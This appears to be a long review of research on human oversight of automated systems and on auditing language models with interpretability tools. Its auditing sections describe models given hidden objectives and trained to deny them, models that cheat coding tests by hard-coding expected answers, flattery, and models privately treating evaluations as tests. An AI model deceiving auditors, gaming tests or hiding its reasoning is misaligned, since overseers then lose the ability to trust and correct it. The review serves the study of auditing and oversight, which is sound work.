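An older experiment had a better result. McGuirl and Sarter tested an aid that advised pilots about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence as it changed followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. When the aid's confidence was low, its advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who rejected all such advice would be right 75% of the time. The same strategy with the Recommender would have been right only 40% of the time. Confidence information is easiest to use when low confidence nearly always means an error, which is another example of a simple and consistent boundary.

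### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is when an operator monitors a usually reliable system less closely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice instead of looking for evidence against it. A complacent navigator stops looking out of the window, while one with automation bias may look, see a boat that is missing from the display and assume the system has already accounted for it.

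It is sensible for operators to check a reliable system less often, because their attention is limited and the checks rarely find errors. This becomes a problem when they overestimate the system's reliability, and explanations can cause this by making the system seem competent. In the assembly-line game, for example, a worker should accept Marvin's advice only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Suppose it is right 75% of the time for some group of objects, and a fluent explanation raises the worker's estimate to 85%. The worker will then accept the advice and lose an average of 1 cent per object.

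Trust may rise even when an explanation is accurate. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, participants trusted the Recommender more with the fuller display, although the Recommender was wrong equally often with both displays. Some extra trust was justified, because participants had been rejecting correct advice. But trusting the system more overall does not help operators tell which advice to trust.

### Knowing how a system works

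Training can give operators a mental model before they start. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who wrote a cover letter using an AI writing assistant. Half watched a video on how to use it, and half watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions.

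People who saw the fuller video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. They also tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their finished letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much.

This result needs replication. A pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the fuller video and 22% of those accepted by the others. The planted mistakes also did not come from the process that the video described. Learning how a language model chooses its next words does not help people anticipate a spelling mistake inserted by a researcher, and may even lead them to think such mistakes are unlikely.

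Knowing how a system works should help operators more when its failures result from the way it works. Rismani and colleagues cite a study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and slows it for traffic ahead. Drivers who understood the system's logic were better able to override unsafe behaviour than drivers who only knew how to operate the controls.

Suppose a car's cruise control ignores stationary objects to avoid braking for every road sign. A driver who knows this can work out that the car may not slow down for a stationary queue. The driver can also foresee that if the car in front changes lanes to avoid the queue, the system will no longer detect a moving car ahead and may speed up. A driver who knows only which button sets the speed would discover this only when it happened.

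The driving result bears directly on safety because it concerns overriding the system, which few of the other experiments measured. Drivers who understand cruise control may differ in other ways, such as experience or caution, so the best test would assign drivers to training at random and then present failures that the training did not mention. It would also help to compare teaching drivers the system's logic, from which they could work out the failures, with teaching them a list of failures. The list is quicker to teach, but the logic may help in situations that the list omits.

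### Written explanations of corrupted data

Developers have begun attaching language models to automated systems so that operators can read a sentence about what the system is doing instead of studying its calculations. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested such explanations for software that estimates German electricity demand and adjusts generation. Three language models, all since superseded, explained each hourly adjustment in one sentence.

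The researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten consecutive hours. The software gives each new reading only partial weight, so its estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations written during this period mentioned that the readings might be wrong.

In one of them, GPT-4o described an increase in generation as a routine response to demand of 52,780 megawatts, slightly above the forecast of 52,300. Actual demand was 52,180 megawatts, below the forecast. The explanation faithfully reported the information the software had used, but it gave the operator a false picture of the grid.

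This result is hard to interpret because the 490-megawatt drift may have been too small for any reasonable monitor to flag. The software's estimates were normally off by about 403 megawatts. Raval and colleagues did not try larger errors or compare the explanations with a simple statistical alarm. All 30 explanations describe the same incident, so they are much weaker evidence than explanations of 30 separate incidents would be.

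In a second test, the language models explained actions that went in the wrong direction, such as reducing generation just before demand rose, although the software's planner had a better option. Two models justified the action in 16 of 20 cases and the third in 19 of 20. They described the mistakes as cautious or as smoothing out demand, and generally got the numbers right.

The instructions encouraged this. The models were asked why the software had chosen the action, which implies that there was a good reason, and were told to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. Raval and colleagues argue that real deployments use similar instructions, but they did not test a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data. The actions were also no more than 5 megawatts on a grid of about 50,000, so these errors of direction would not have endangered the supply.

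No human operators took part, so the study shows that the explanations contained no warning of a problem, but not that they would mislead an experienced grid operator, who might distrust the readings for other reasons. Raval and colleagues suggest a first experiment in which about ten people would try to identify the explanations based on corrupted data. They also propose, but have not tested, giving the language model a second demand estimate from an independent source. An operator could use the same estimate directly, since a display with both readings side by side would show a 600-megawatt gap even if the written explanation omitted it.

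## Reading a language model's internals to predict its behaviour

Developers preparing to release a language model, and auditors checking it, need to predict what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried. They may have weeks to do this, while a grid operator may have minutes to decide whether a reading is wrong. White-box access lets developers and auditors examine the model's activations as well as its answers.

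Most tests of this work use an AI agent in place of a human auditor. The agent gets the information an auditor would have, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and makes a prediction. This lets researchers repeat the same audit hundreds of times, but the results may not apply to human auditors. One agent received up to about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a single tool, more than most people would read. An experienced auditor might also follow up a clue that an agent ignores. Most of the agents were also older models, and stronger ones might make better use of the same tools.

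### What the tools take in and give out

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | A prompt and the model's possible answers | A score for each part of the prompt, showing how strongly a small change there would shift the answer |
| Sparse autoencoder | The activation at one token | A list of active features, each with a short label |
| Natural-language autoencoder | The activation at one token | A written description of the activation |
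| Activation oracle | Activations from a stretch of text, and a question | A written answer |

Gradient attribution is the only one of the four that measures influence on the answer. If a model must answer yes or no, the tool takes the difference between its scores for the two answers, Δ = score(yes) − score(no). It then calculates how fast Δ would change if the numbers representing each token changed slightly. Adding up the results for the tokens in "$50,000" gives a score for the price. A variant called relevance patching (RelP) changes how the calculation passes back through the network.

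*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two copies of a language model trained together. One copy turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error between the original and rebuilt activations. The trained pair recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

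This training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the numbers, and does not directly reward truth. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. The descriptions usually get the theme right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, demonstrated one on a model playing Taboo, where it had to lead the user to the word "tree" without using it. The oracle revealed both the word and the goal. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. An auditor who already had the text would then learn nothing new.

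### When asking would have been enough

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider version of this problem, which it calls the elicitation confounder. An auditor may credit white-box access for a discovery that they could have made by questioning the model. To find out what the tool adds, researchers have to compare it with questioning the model under the same limits.

Zhong and colleagues also derive an upper bound on what a tool can add. Let *D* be the examples of the model's behaviour that the auditor has seen, *V* the model's explanation of itself, and *W* the tool's output. *X* is a new input and *Y* is the model's yes-or-no answer to it. If Acc* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the listed information, then

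0 ≤ Acc*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √( ½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

The term *I* is the average information that the tool's output adds about the answer for someone who already knows the examples, the explanation and the new input. The gain in accuracy is at most the square root of half this information. If the tool adds 0.02 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the auditor could already work out, the gain is zero.

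The proof uses the fact that the best predictor always chooses the more likely answer. Seeing the tool's output changes the probability of "yes", and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this average based on how much information the output gives about the answer.

The bound applies to an ideal predictor. A real auditor might miss a pattern in the examples until a tool highlights it, so a tool that adds no information could still help. An auditor may also fail to use information that the tool does add.

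### A hidden rule for buying a car

To test the tools, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow hidden rules. Some models decided whether to buy a car, others whether to watch a film or whether a request violated a policy. Each rule used one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule correctly, and a third learned to give a confident explanation based on entirely different facts. The rest learned only to answer.

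Suppose a model's hidden rule is to buy a new car if it costs less than $60,000 and a used car if it costs less than $45,000. This rule is made up, but it has the same form as the real ones. The model answers yes to a new black BMW with five seats for $50,000. A faithful explanation would be that the car is new and costs less than $60,000. A misleading one might be that the car is black and has more than four seats. An auditor who believed the misleading explanation would expect the model to answer yes to a used one at the same price, but it would answer no.

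Without an explanation, the auditor has only ten randomly chosen examples. If most of the recommended cars happen to be black, colour will look important. Gradient attribution should give high scores to condition and price and a low one to colour, so the auditor can rule colour out. But it does not show the price limits, so if the examples include no new car priced between $52,000 and $70,000, the limit for new cars could be anywhere in that range.

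In the experiment, one language model wrote a rule based on the ten examples and any extra information, and another applied this rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the hidden-rule model's answers.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation learned | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
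| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. Circuit tracing maps the chain of internal features that leads to an output.

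Asking the model worked best when its explanation was faithful. When the explanation was missing or misleading, the gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points, and no other white-box tool gave a reliable gain.

RelP was much better at identifying which facts mattered. For models without explanations, it added 17 points on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named facts, while accuracy rose by only 5 points. As in the car example, an auditor who knows the right facts may still get the limits wrong.

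RelP's advantage was about 10 points when the auditor had only three examples and no faithful explanation, and it shrank with more examples. It would probably be even smaller in a real audit, because the auditor here could not choose the examples. A real auditor could enter the same BMW as a used car and see whether the answer changed, much as GPT-6 Astra did when it audited the stroke models.

Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools were measuring. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for RelP and 19% for plain gradients, but at most about 2% for the other tools they analysed. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored, so "brand" might score highly whether or not the model used it.

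An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the audit. The best was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three tools on oddities that had arisen by themselves in ordinary language models. Their system, CHIVE, finds and investigates such behaviour in four steps:

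1. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations.
2. An AI investigator reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in several ways, usually between 5 and 15, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

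One investigation examined an error that Google's Gemma 3 model made about the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, but when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. A developer who knows this can expect the same mistake wherever a misleading name suggests a range.

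Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test counterfactual simulatability. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. On 1,294 edits for Gemma, its AUC was 0.814 with the conversation alone, 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder, 0.810 with an activation oracle and 0.808 with a natural-language autoencoder.

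The tools also did not help on a second target model or with two other predictors. The score of one of these predictors, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. Neither allowing more tool calls nor searching overnight for better instructions made a difference.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But "xqc" is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers. Opus had leaned towards the right answer without the descriptions,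 but with them it wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The descriptions also made Opus predict more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% for edits that did not. These changes roughly cancel out in the overall score, but an auditor mainly worried about missing a trigger would be worse off with the descriptions.

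Opus was allowed to read Gemma's activations but not change them, because changing them comes close to running the experiment. A developer doesn't have this restriction, and a full investigation costs about $2 in fees for the AI investigator. For any behaviour that a prompt edit can explain, making the edit works better than predicting its result from activations.

Developers need the tools more for questions they cannot answer with a simple edit, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier task a bad sign for these harder ones. This is reasonable, but the tasks differ, and a tool that cannot link a cue to its effect might still detect something that is not in the text.

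### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues had more success using the experiments as training data. They trained two models on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 questions respectively. After each of its own responses, a model was asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Both models became much better at predicting the effects of new edits and did about as well as Opus.

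The improvement carried over to a different kind of question. The models judged who was in the wrong in personal disputes after the user had stated an opinion, then predicted whether they would have answered differently without that opinion. In the table, a hit means correctly predicting a different answer, and a false alarm means predicting one when the answer would have stayed the same.

| Model | Hits before training | False alarms before | Hits after training | False alarms after |
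|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

Before training, the smaller model always predicted a different answer and the larger one never did. Training made the smaller model's predictions useful. The larger model still missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer. However, the probabilities behind its yes-or-no replies were more informative than the replies.

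Models trained to predict their own behaviour seem to improve by learning how a model has behaved in the past, rather than by using access to their own internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. Similarly, in the experiment with questions about images, people learned more from practice with feedback than from explanations.

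The models were trained to explain their behaviour in their own words. Their explanations helped weaker language models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

### Searching for an unknown behaviour

CHIVE gives the predictor a behaviour and a possible cause, but an audit before release may start with neither. In *AuditBench*, published in February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues created 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flattered the user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests, and some gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The team also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

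The auditor, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone.

The benefit of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. They planted the behaviour by training each model on either documents that described it or sample conversations that showed it. The models also received one of two kinds of training against confession. With the weaker kind, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% for models trained on conversations. With the stronger kind, which explicitly penalised confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

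Three black-box techniques worked better, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% across all the models. In these, the model continued plain text, wrote the user's next message, or completed an answer whose first words the auditor had chosen. In each case, a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the techniques were no better than ordinary chat, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation the agent never used it. The advantage largely disappeared for the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

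One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In one set of runs, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. An activation oracle raised the number of successes to 14, and two of the black-box techniques each raised it to 15.

None of the white-box tools helped the agent find favouritism in the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. But when the models had to write the user's next message, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

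The agent sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from an accurate clue, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A programmer might have made the connection, so this result may be among those that would change most with human auditors.

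Every model had a planted behaviour and the agent always had ten guesses, so false alarms did not lower the success rate. An agent that made nine wrong guesses and one correct one would get a perfect score.

### How the test models affect the results

Planting a behaviour gives researchers a known answer to check against, but it can also change the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, published in October, measured this damage and compared it with how well the tools worked. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it.)

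Wang and colleagues tested 80 of Pando's car-buying models. On average, the models kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. They then trained new models on the same rules using a method that compares preferred and rejected answers. This reduced the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. In one example, the released model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, but the retrained one did.

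Pando may therefore underrate both the logit lens and simple questioning. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on small models with simple rules are unlikely to succeed in real audits. That argument is weaker if planting the rules made the models harder to read.

Planting a behaviour can also make it easier to find. In the Taboo game, the word "tree" stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is why tools that succeed on planted behaviour failed in their test. The cause of the `randomNum` error was a word already in the prompt, so nothing in the activations stood out.

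There is also no simple way to correct for these effects. Wang and colleagues trained another 163 models to give medical answers biased by the patient's gender, age or race, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. White-box tools helped the AI auditor find the racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding the age bias. Models with the racial bias showed more of it in their activations if they had better medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias showed less of it if they were better at chatting. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage caused the differences.

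### Audits that found something

In the best-known success, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. Three did, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a team with a sparse autoencoder won, and that its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. With only four teams, it is hard to separate the tool's effect from its users' skill.

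In that game and similar ones, the tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder version without that data. An AI auditor had to find the single motivation behind a model's dozens of quirks, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural-language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

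The same tool helped fix a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt entirely in English. The tool's descriptions of the activations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was not English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English while the replies were left in the original language.

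Karvonen and colleagues question how much the tool contributed. They described the language problem and three other behaviours from the same work to two older Claude models, without revealing the causes. For every behaviour, in at least six of ten attempts, each model's first three guesses included the cause that the tool had found. A developer might therefore have reached the same idea by asking a chatbot. The test may be a little too easy, since the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes. A tool could also help a developer choose between plausible guesses, but CHIVE found no gain on that kind of task.

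The tools may be more useful for detecting what a model leaves out of its answers. Anthropic reports that natural-language descriptions of a model's internal activity showed signs that it was treating its situation as a test in 16% of trials that checked for destructive behaviour during coding, although it never mentioned this in its responses. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% in ordinary use. If these readings are right, an auditor who read only the responses would put too much weight on the model's good behaviour in those trials.

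Nobody can check the tool's readings of suspicion in the model against a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer such readings after rewriting the tests to be more realistic. This is consistent with the tool detecting suspicion, but also with it simply reconstructing the text and describing it as artificial.

### Finding a problem and finding none

Nanda argues that interpretability is better at showing that a model has a problem than at showing that it has none. Developers who find a problem can investigate it by other means, but finding nothing may only mean that they missed something. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that researchers will never understand enough of a model to be sure that the unexplained part contains no deception. He does not expect any other method to provide a guarantee either, but still considers partial tools useful.

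An audit that finds a hidden objective can be much more informative than one that finds none. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective. An audit finds it in 15% of those models, roughly the best rate in Anthropic's harder game, and wrongly reports one in 1% of the others. Among 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 15, wrongly flag 9 and miss 85.

| Result of the audit | Models with a hidden objective | Models without one | Chance of a hidden objective |
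|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an objective | 15 | 9 | 63% |
| Finds nothing | 85 | 891 | 9% |

Finding a hidden objective raises the probability that the model has one from 10% to 63%, whereas finding nothing lowers it only to 9%. The audit would have to catch about 91% of hidden objectives for finding nothing to lower the probability to 1%. Repeating the same audit may not help much, because it could miss the same objective for the same reason each time.

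A discovery is also informative only if false alarms are rare. If the audit produced a false alarm for 5% of sound models, it would flag 45 of them, and the probability that a flagged model really had the objective would be only 25%.

Two predictions by Opus in earlier CHIVE runs show how hard it is to reason from missing evidence. In one, Gemma had recommended a model that cannot generate text as the best choice for a chatbot, and the proposed edit was a reminder that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The tool's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that do not, so Opus lowered its estimate that the reminder would help from 50% to 25%. The lower estimate was more accurate, since Gemma repeated the mistake.

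In the other case, Gemma had turned a headline about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story about secret charity. The proposed edit replaced "crew" with "fans". Nothing in the description of the word "crew" pointed to charity, so Opus lowered its estimate that the edit would remove the charity story from 34% to 20%. The edit did remove it, so Opus was wrong this time, although the missing evidence looked much the same in both cases.

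An auditor can't judge how far to trust a clean result without knowing how often the audit misses a real problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples needed to measure this for deception, because they cannot confidently label a model's behaviour as deceptive or honest. Researchers do have known labels for behaviours they plant themselves, but the average success rate across AuditBench's tools was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group a new model resembles. METR's reviewers had a similar doubt about the methods behind Anthropic's low risk rating.

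## Managing failures when the internals stay unexplained

An operator may have to run a system that nobody can explain and that no audit can clear with much confidence. The operator can still use a forecast of failure, provided it leads to an action. A driver who expects phantom braking under a certain bridge can take another road, rest a foot over the accelerator or drive that stretch by hand. A precaution like this is worthwhile if

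chance of failure × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

Suppose an episode of phantom braking, in which the car brakes needlessly, is 50 times as bad as the effort of driving a stretch by hand, which would prevent it. Taking over is then worthwhile on stretches where the chance of phantom braking is above 2%. A driver who knows only that it happens on 1% of stretches should leave the automation on everywhere. But suppose the driver also learns that half of the episodes happen on the 5% of stretches that pass under a bridge. The chance is then 10% under bridges and about 0.5% elsewhere, so the driver should take over only at bridges.

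A failure forecast is useful because it separates risky periods of operation from ordinary ones. As long as conditions stay the same, a record of past failures can do this as well as an explanation of the system's internals can.

### Judging a model as doctors judge a drug

Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. For nearly a century they prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. One position in medical ethics is therefore that hospitals should judge an opaque model by careful testing, as they would a drug. If the opaque model is more accurate, rejecting it for a simpler one means more missed diagnoses and more unnecessary tests.

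Supporters of this view add that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, because in theory this made cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, since they know the relevant causes almost completely, but medical knowledge is much less complete.

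On this view, the pneumonia models that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk correctly forecast who would die under the usual care. The ratings became dangerous only if a hospital used them to decide who should receive that care. A readable model would not prevent this misuse, and might encourage it if people mistake the associations they can see for causes. The same view implies that regulators should approve a model for a specific decision, as they approve a drug for a specific illness, and that developers should test it against ordinary practice in a trial and keep checking it afterwards.

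That account of the error is fair, but the researchers found the error by reading a rule. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit would also have exposed it, but only after some asthmatic patients had gone without intensive care.

The comparison with drugs is also limited because a developer can update a model overnight, whereas a pill keeps the same ingredients. A reliability figure also holds only for conditions like those in the test, and operators meet new ones. If a hospital buys a different scanner, its doctors have to decide whether the old figure still applies. Knowing what the model relies on would help them. For example, a classifier that has learned to look for one hospital's tag on an X-ray will probably fail at a hospital that uses another tag.

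Doctors also have information that the model lacks. If a patient has just started a new medicine, the doctor may want to adjust the model's estimate, but needs to know whether the estimate already accounts for the medicine.

A review of this debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. The distinction is reasonable because a doctor who makes the final decision can weigh the output against other evidence. This protection depends on how often the doctor catches the model's errors, and the experiments with decision aids suggest people often miss them.

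### Handlers instead of explanations

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations of AI weapons help designers and troubleshooters much more than the people who use the weapons in combat, because designers and troubleshooters have time to study the explanations and can change the system.

If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. An explanation written beforehand would have to list everything that might affect the weapon's decisions, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. If someone supervises the weapon, a short explanation may omit the factor that is about to cause a mistake, and a full one takes too long to read. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and assume that anyone with general training can supervise any explainable system.

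Wood would prefer to pair each opaque system with a handler who trains with it, as soldiers train with combat dogs. Wood's dog, Buddy, sniffs in at least six distinguishable ways, including one for when he hopes there is food nearby and another for when he knows there is. The second is faster and more frantic, but that description doesn't help a stranger who has never seen Buddy sniff normally. An animal psychologist may understand why dogs behave as they do and still predict Buddy's behavior less well than Wood can.

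Wood also discusses the US cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system was probably opaque to the crew in practice, but Wood attributes the disaster to poor cooperation, both between people and machines and between military units, and thinks better communication would have prevented it.

The experiment with questions about images supports part of this argument, since people learned to predict that system from feedback and not from explanations. But Wood gives no measurements of how well handlers predict AI systems, and the comparison with dogs is weakest where operators most need help. A software update can change how an AI system behaves, and nothing comparable happens to a dog. A neural network can also fail on a scene that looks ordinary to a person, whereas a dog shares many of its handler's senses.

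New situations also make failures harder to anticipate. Holland Michel's UNIDIR report, which Wood quotes, describes a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Its operators cannot know exactly what it will do because they cannot know what it will encounter. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers, and that the real test is whether someone can predict what the drone will do in a given situation. That seems right, but a handler's experience is of limited use in a situation new to both the handler and the drone.

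Operators can also draw the wrong conclusion from watching a system, as the driver in the cyclist test discovered from the concept display. Wood could answer that the test allowed time to study the display. But the explanation helped the driver as well as the engineers, so explanations may be useful in training operators even if they are too slow to use in combat.

### Telling people where a system fails

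Developers often know about a weakness in a model that they cannot easily fix, because retraining may introduce other failures and suitable training data can be expensive. They can still warn the model's users. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short warnings about the kinds of case in which a model performs badly. The warnings describe what the model tends to do but not why.

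The researchers recruited 225 people online and had each of them classify 30 cases. They assigned some to work alone, some to see an AI's answers, and some to see the answers plus a warning whenever a case belonged to one of two problem groups. The AI was staged, and the researchers chose its errors in advance. It was right about 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one problem group and one of five in the other. Its overall accuracy was 73%, although participants were told to expect 90%.

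| Task | Problem groups | Gain from AI with warnings, compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words, and reviews with more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points |
| Identifying birds | Two similar wrens, and two similar woodpeckers | 0 to 16 points |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers, and meadows and golf courses | No detectable difference |

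Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with warnings than with the AI's answers alone in any of the tasks. People labelling satellite images were already right about 90% of the time without help, so a weaker AI could not help them much.

The woodpecker task provides the best evidence that a warning can help people catch failures. People who saw only the AI's answers identified woodpeckers less accurately than people working alone, which suggests that they accepted wrong answers they could have corrected. People who also saw the warning were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the answers. They knew when to doubt the AI, and could look at the bird and decide for themselves.

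The warnings did not help people correct the AI on the problem groups of hotel reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Yet each review had only two possible answers, so if the AI was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer in both problem groups and accepted it everywhere else would have judged 26 of the 30 reviews correctly, or 87%. Participants averaged below the AI's own 73%. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than an accuracy figure.

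The warnings also seem to have made people rely more on the AI in ordinary cases, although the difference from people who saw no warnings was not statistically clear. This helped here because the AI was right about 95% of those cases. The extra reliance could be harmful if the developer has missed a weakness, because people may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the AI is reliable.

Someone therefore has to find the model's weak spots first, which doesn't require access to its internals. For example, a developer could warn users in one sentence that misleading input names confuse Gemma 3, as CHIVE found.

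### Learning rules about when to rely on a system

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for such warnings and taught them to people before they started work. Their method also takes account of what people are good at. A model's weakness on night-time images matters less if people are even worse at them. The method has four steps:

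1. Researchers record how people decide alone, and when they choose to rely on the AI.
2. An algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by changing how much they rely on the AI.
3. A language model describes each group in words. The software then finds cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises it.
4. People study the groups in short lessons. They try an example, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule and browse similar cases.

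The second step measures the benefit of a rule by adding up the errors it would prevent:

gain = errors people make now − errors they would make by following the rule

For example, one group contained images of uncongested highways at night. Its first description did not include traffic conditions. After the software found a similar image of a busy city street that did not belong to the group, the language model added that the road was clear.

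In the main experiment, people had to find traffic lights in blurred road images. The AI was right 78% of the time and people working alone 72%. Onboarding raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% compared with no onboarding.

The method did not help with a second task, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Participants saw answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5, a now long-outdated model that was right 69% of the time. Onboarding had no effect, and recommendations about when to rely on the model made participants less accurate when shown without onboarding. One possible reason is that it was hard to see where the model would fail, since questions a language model gets wrong may look much like those it gets right.

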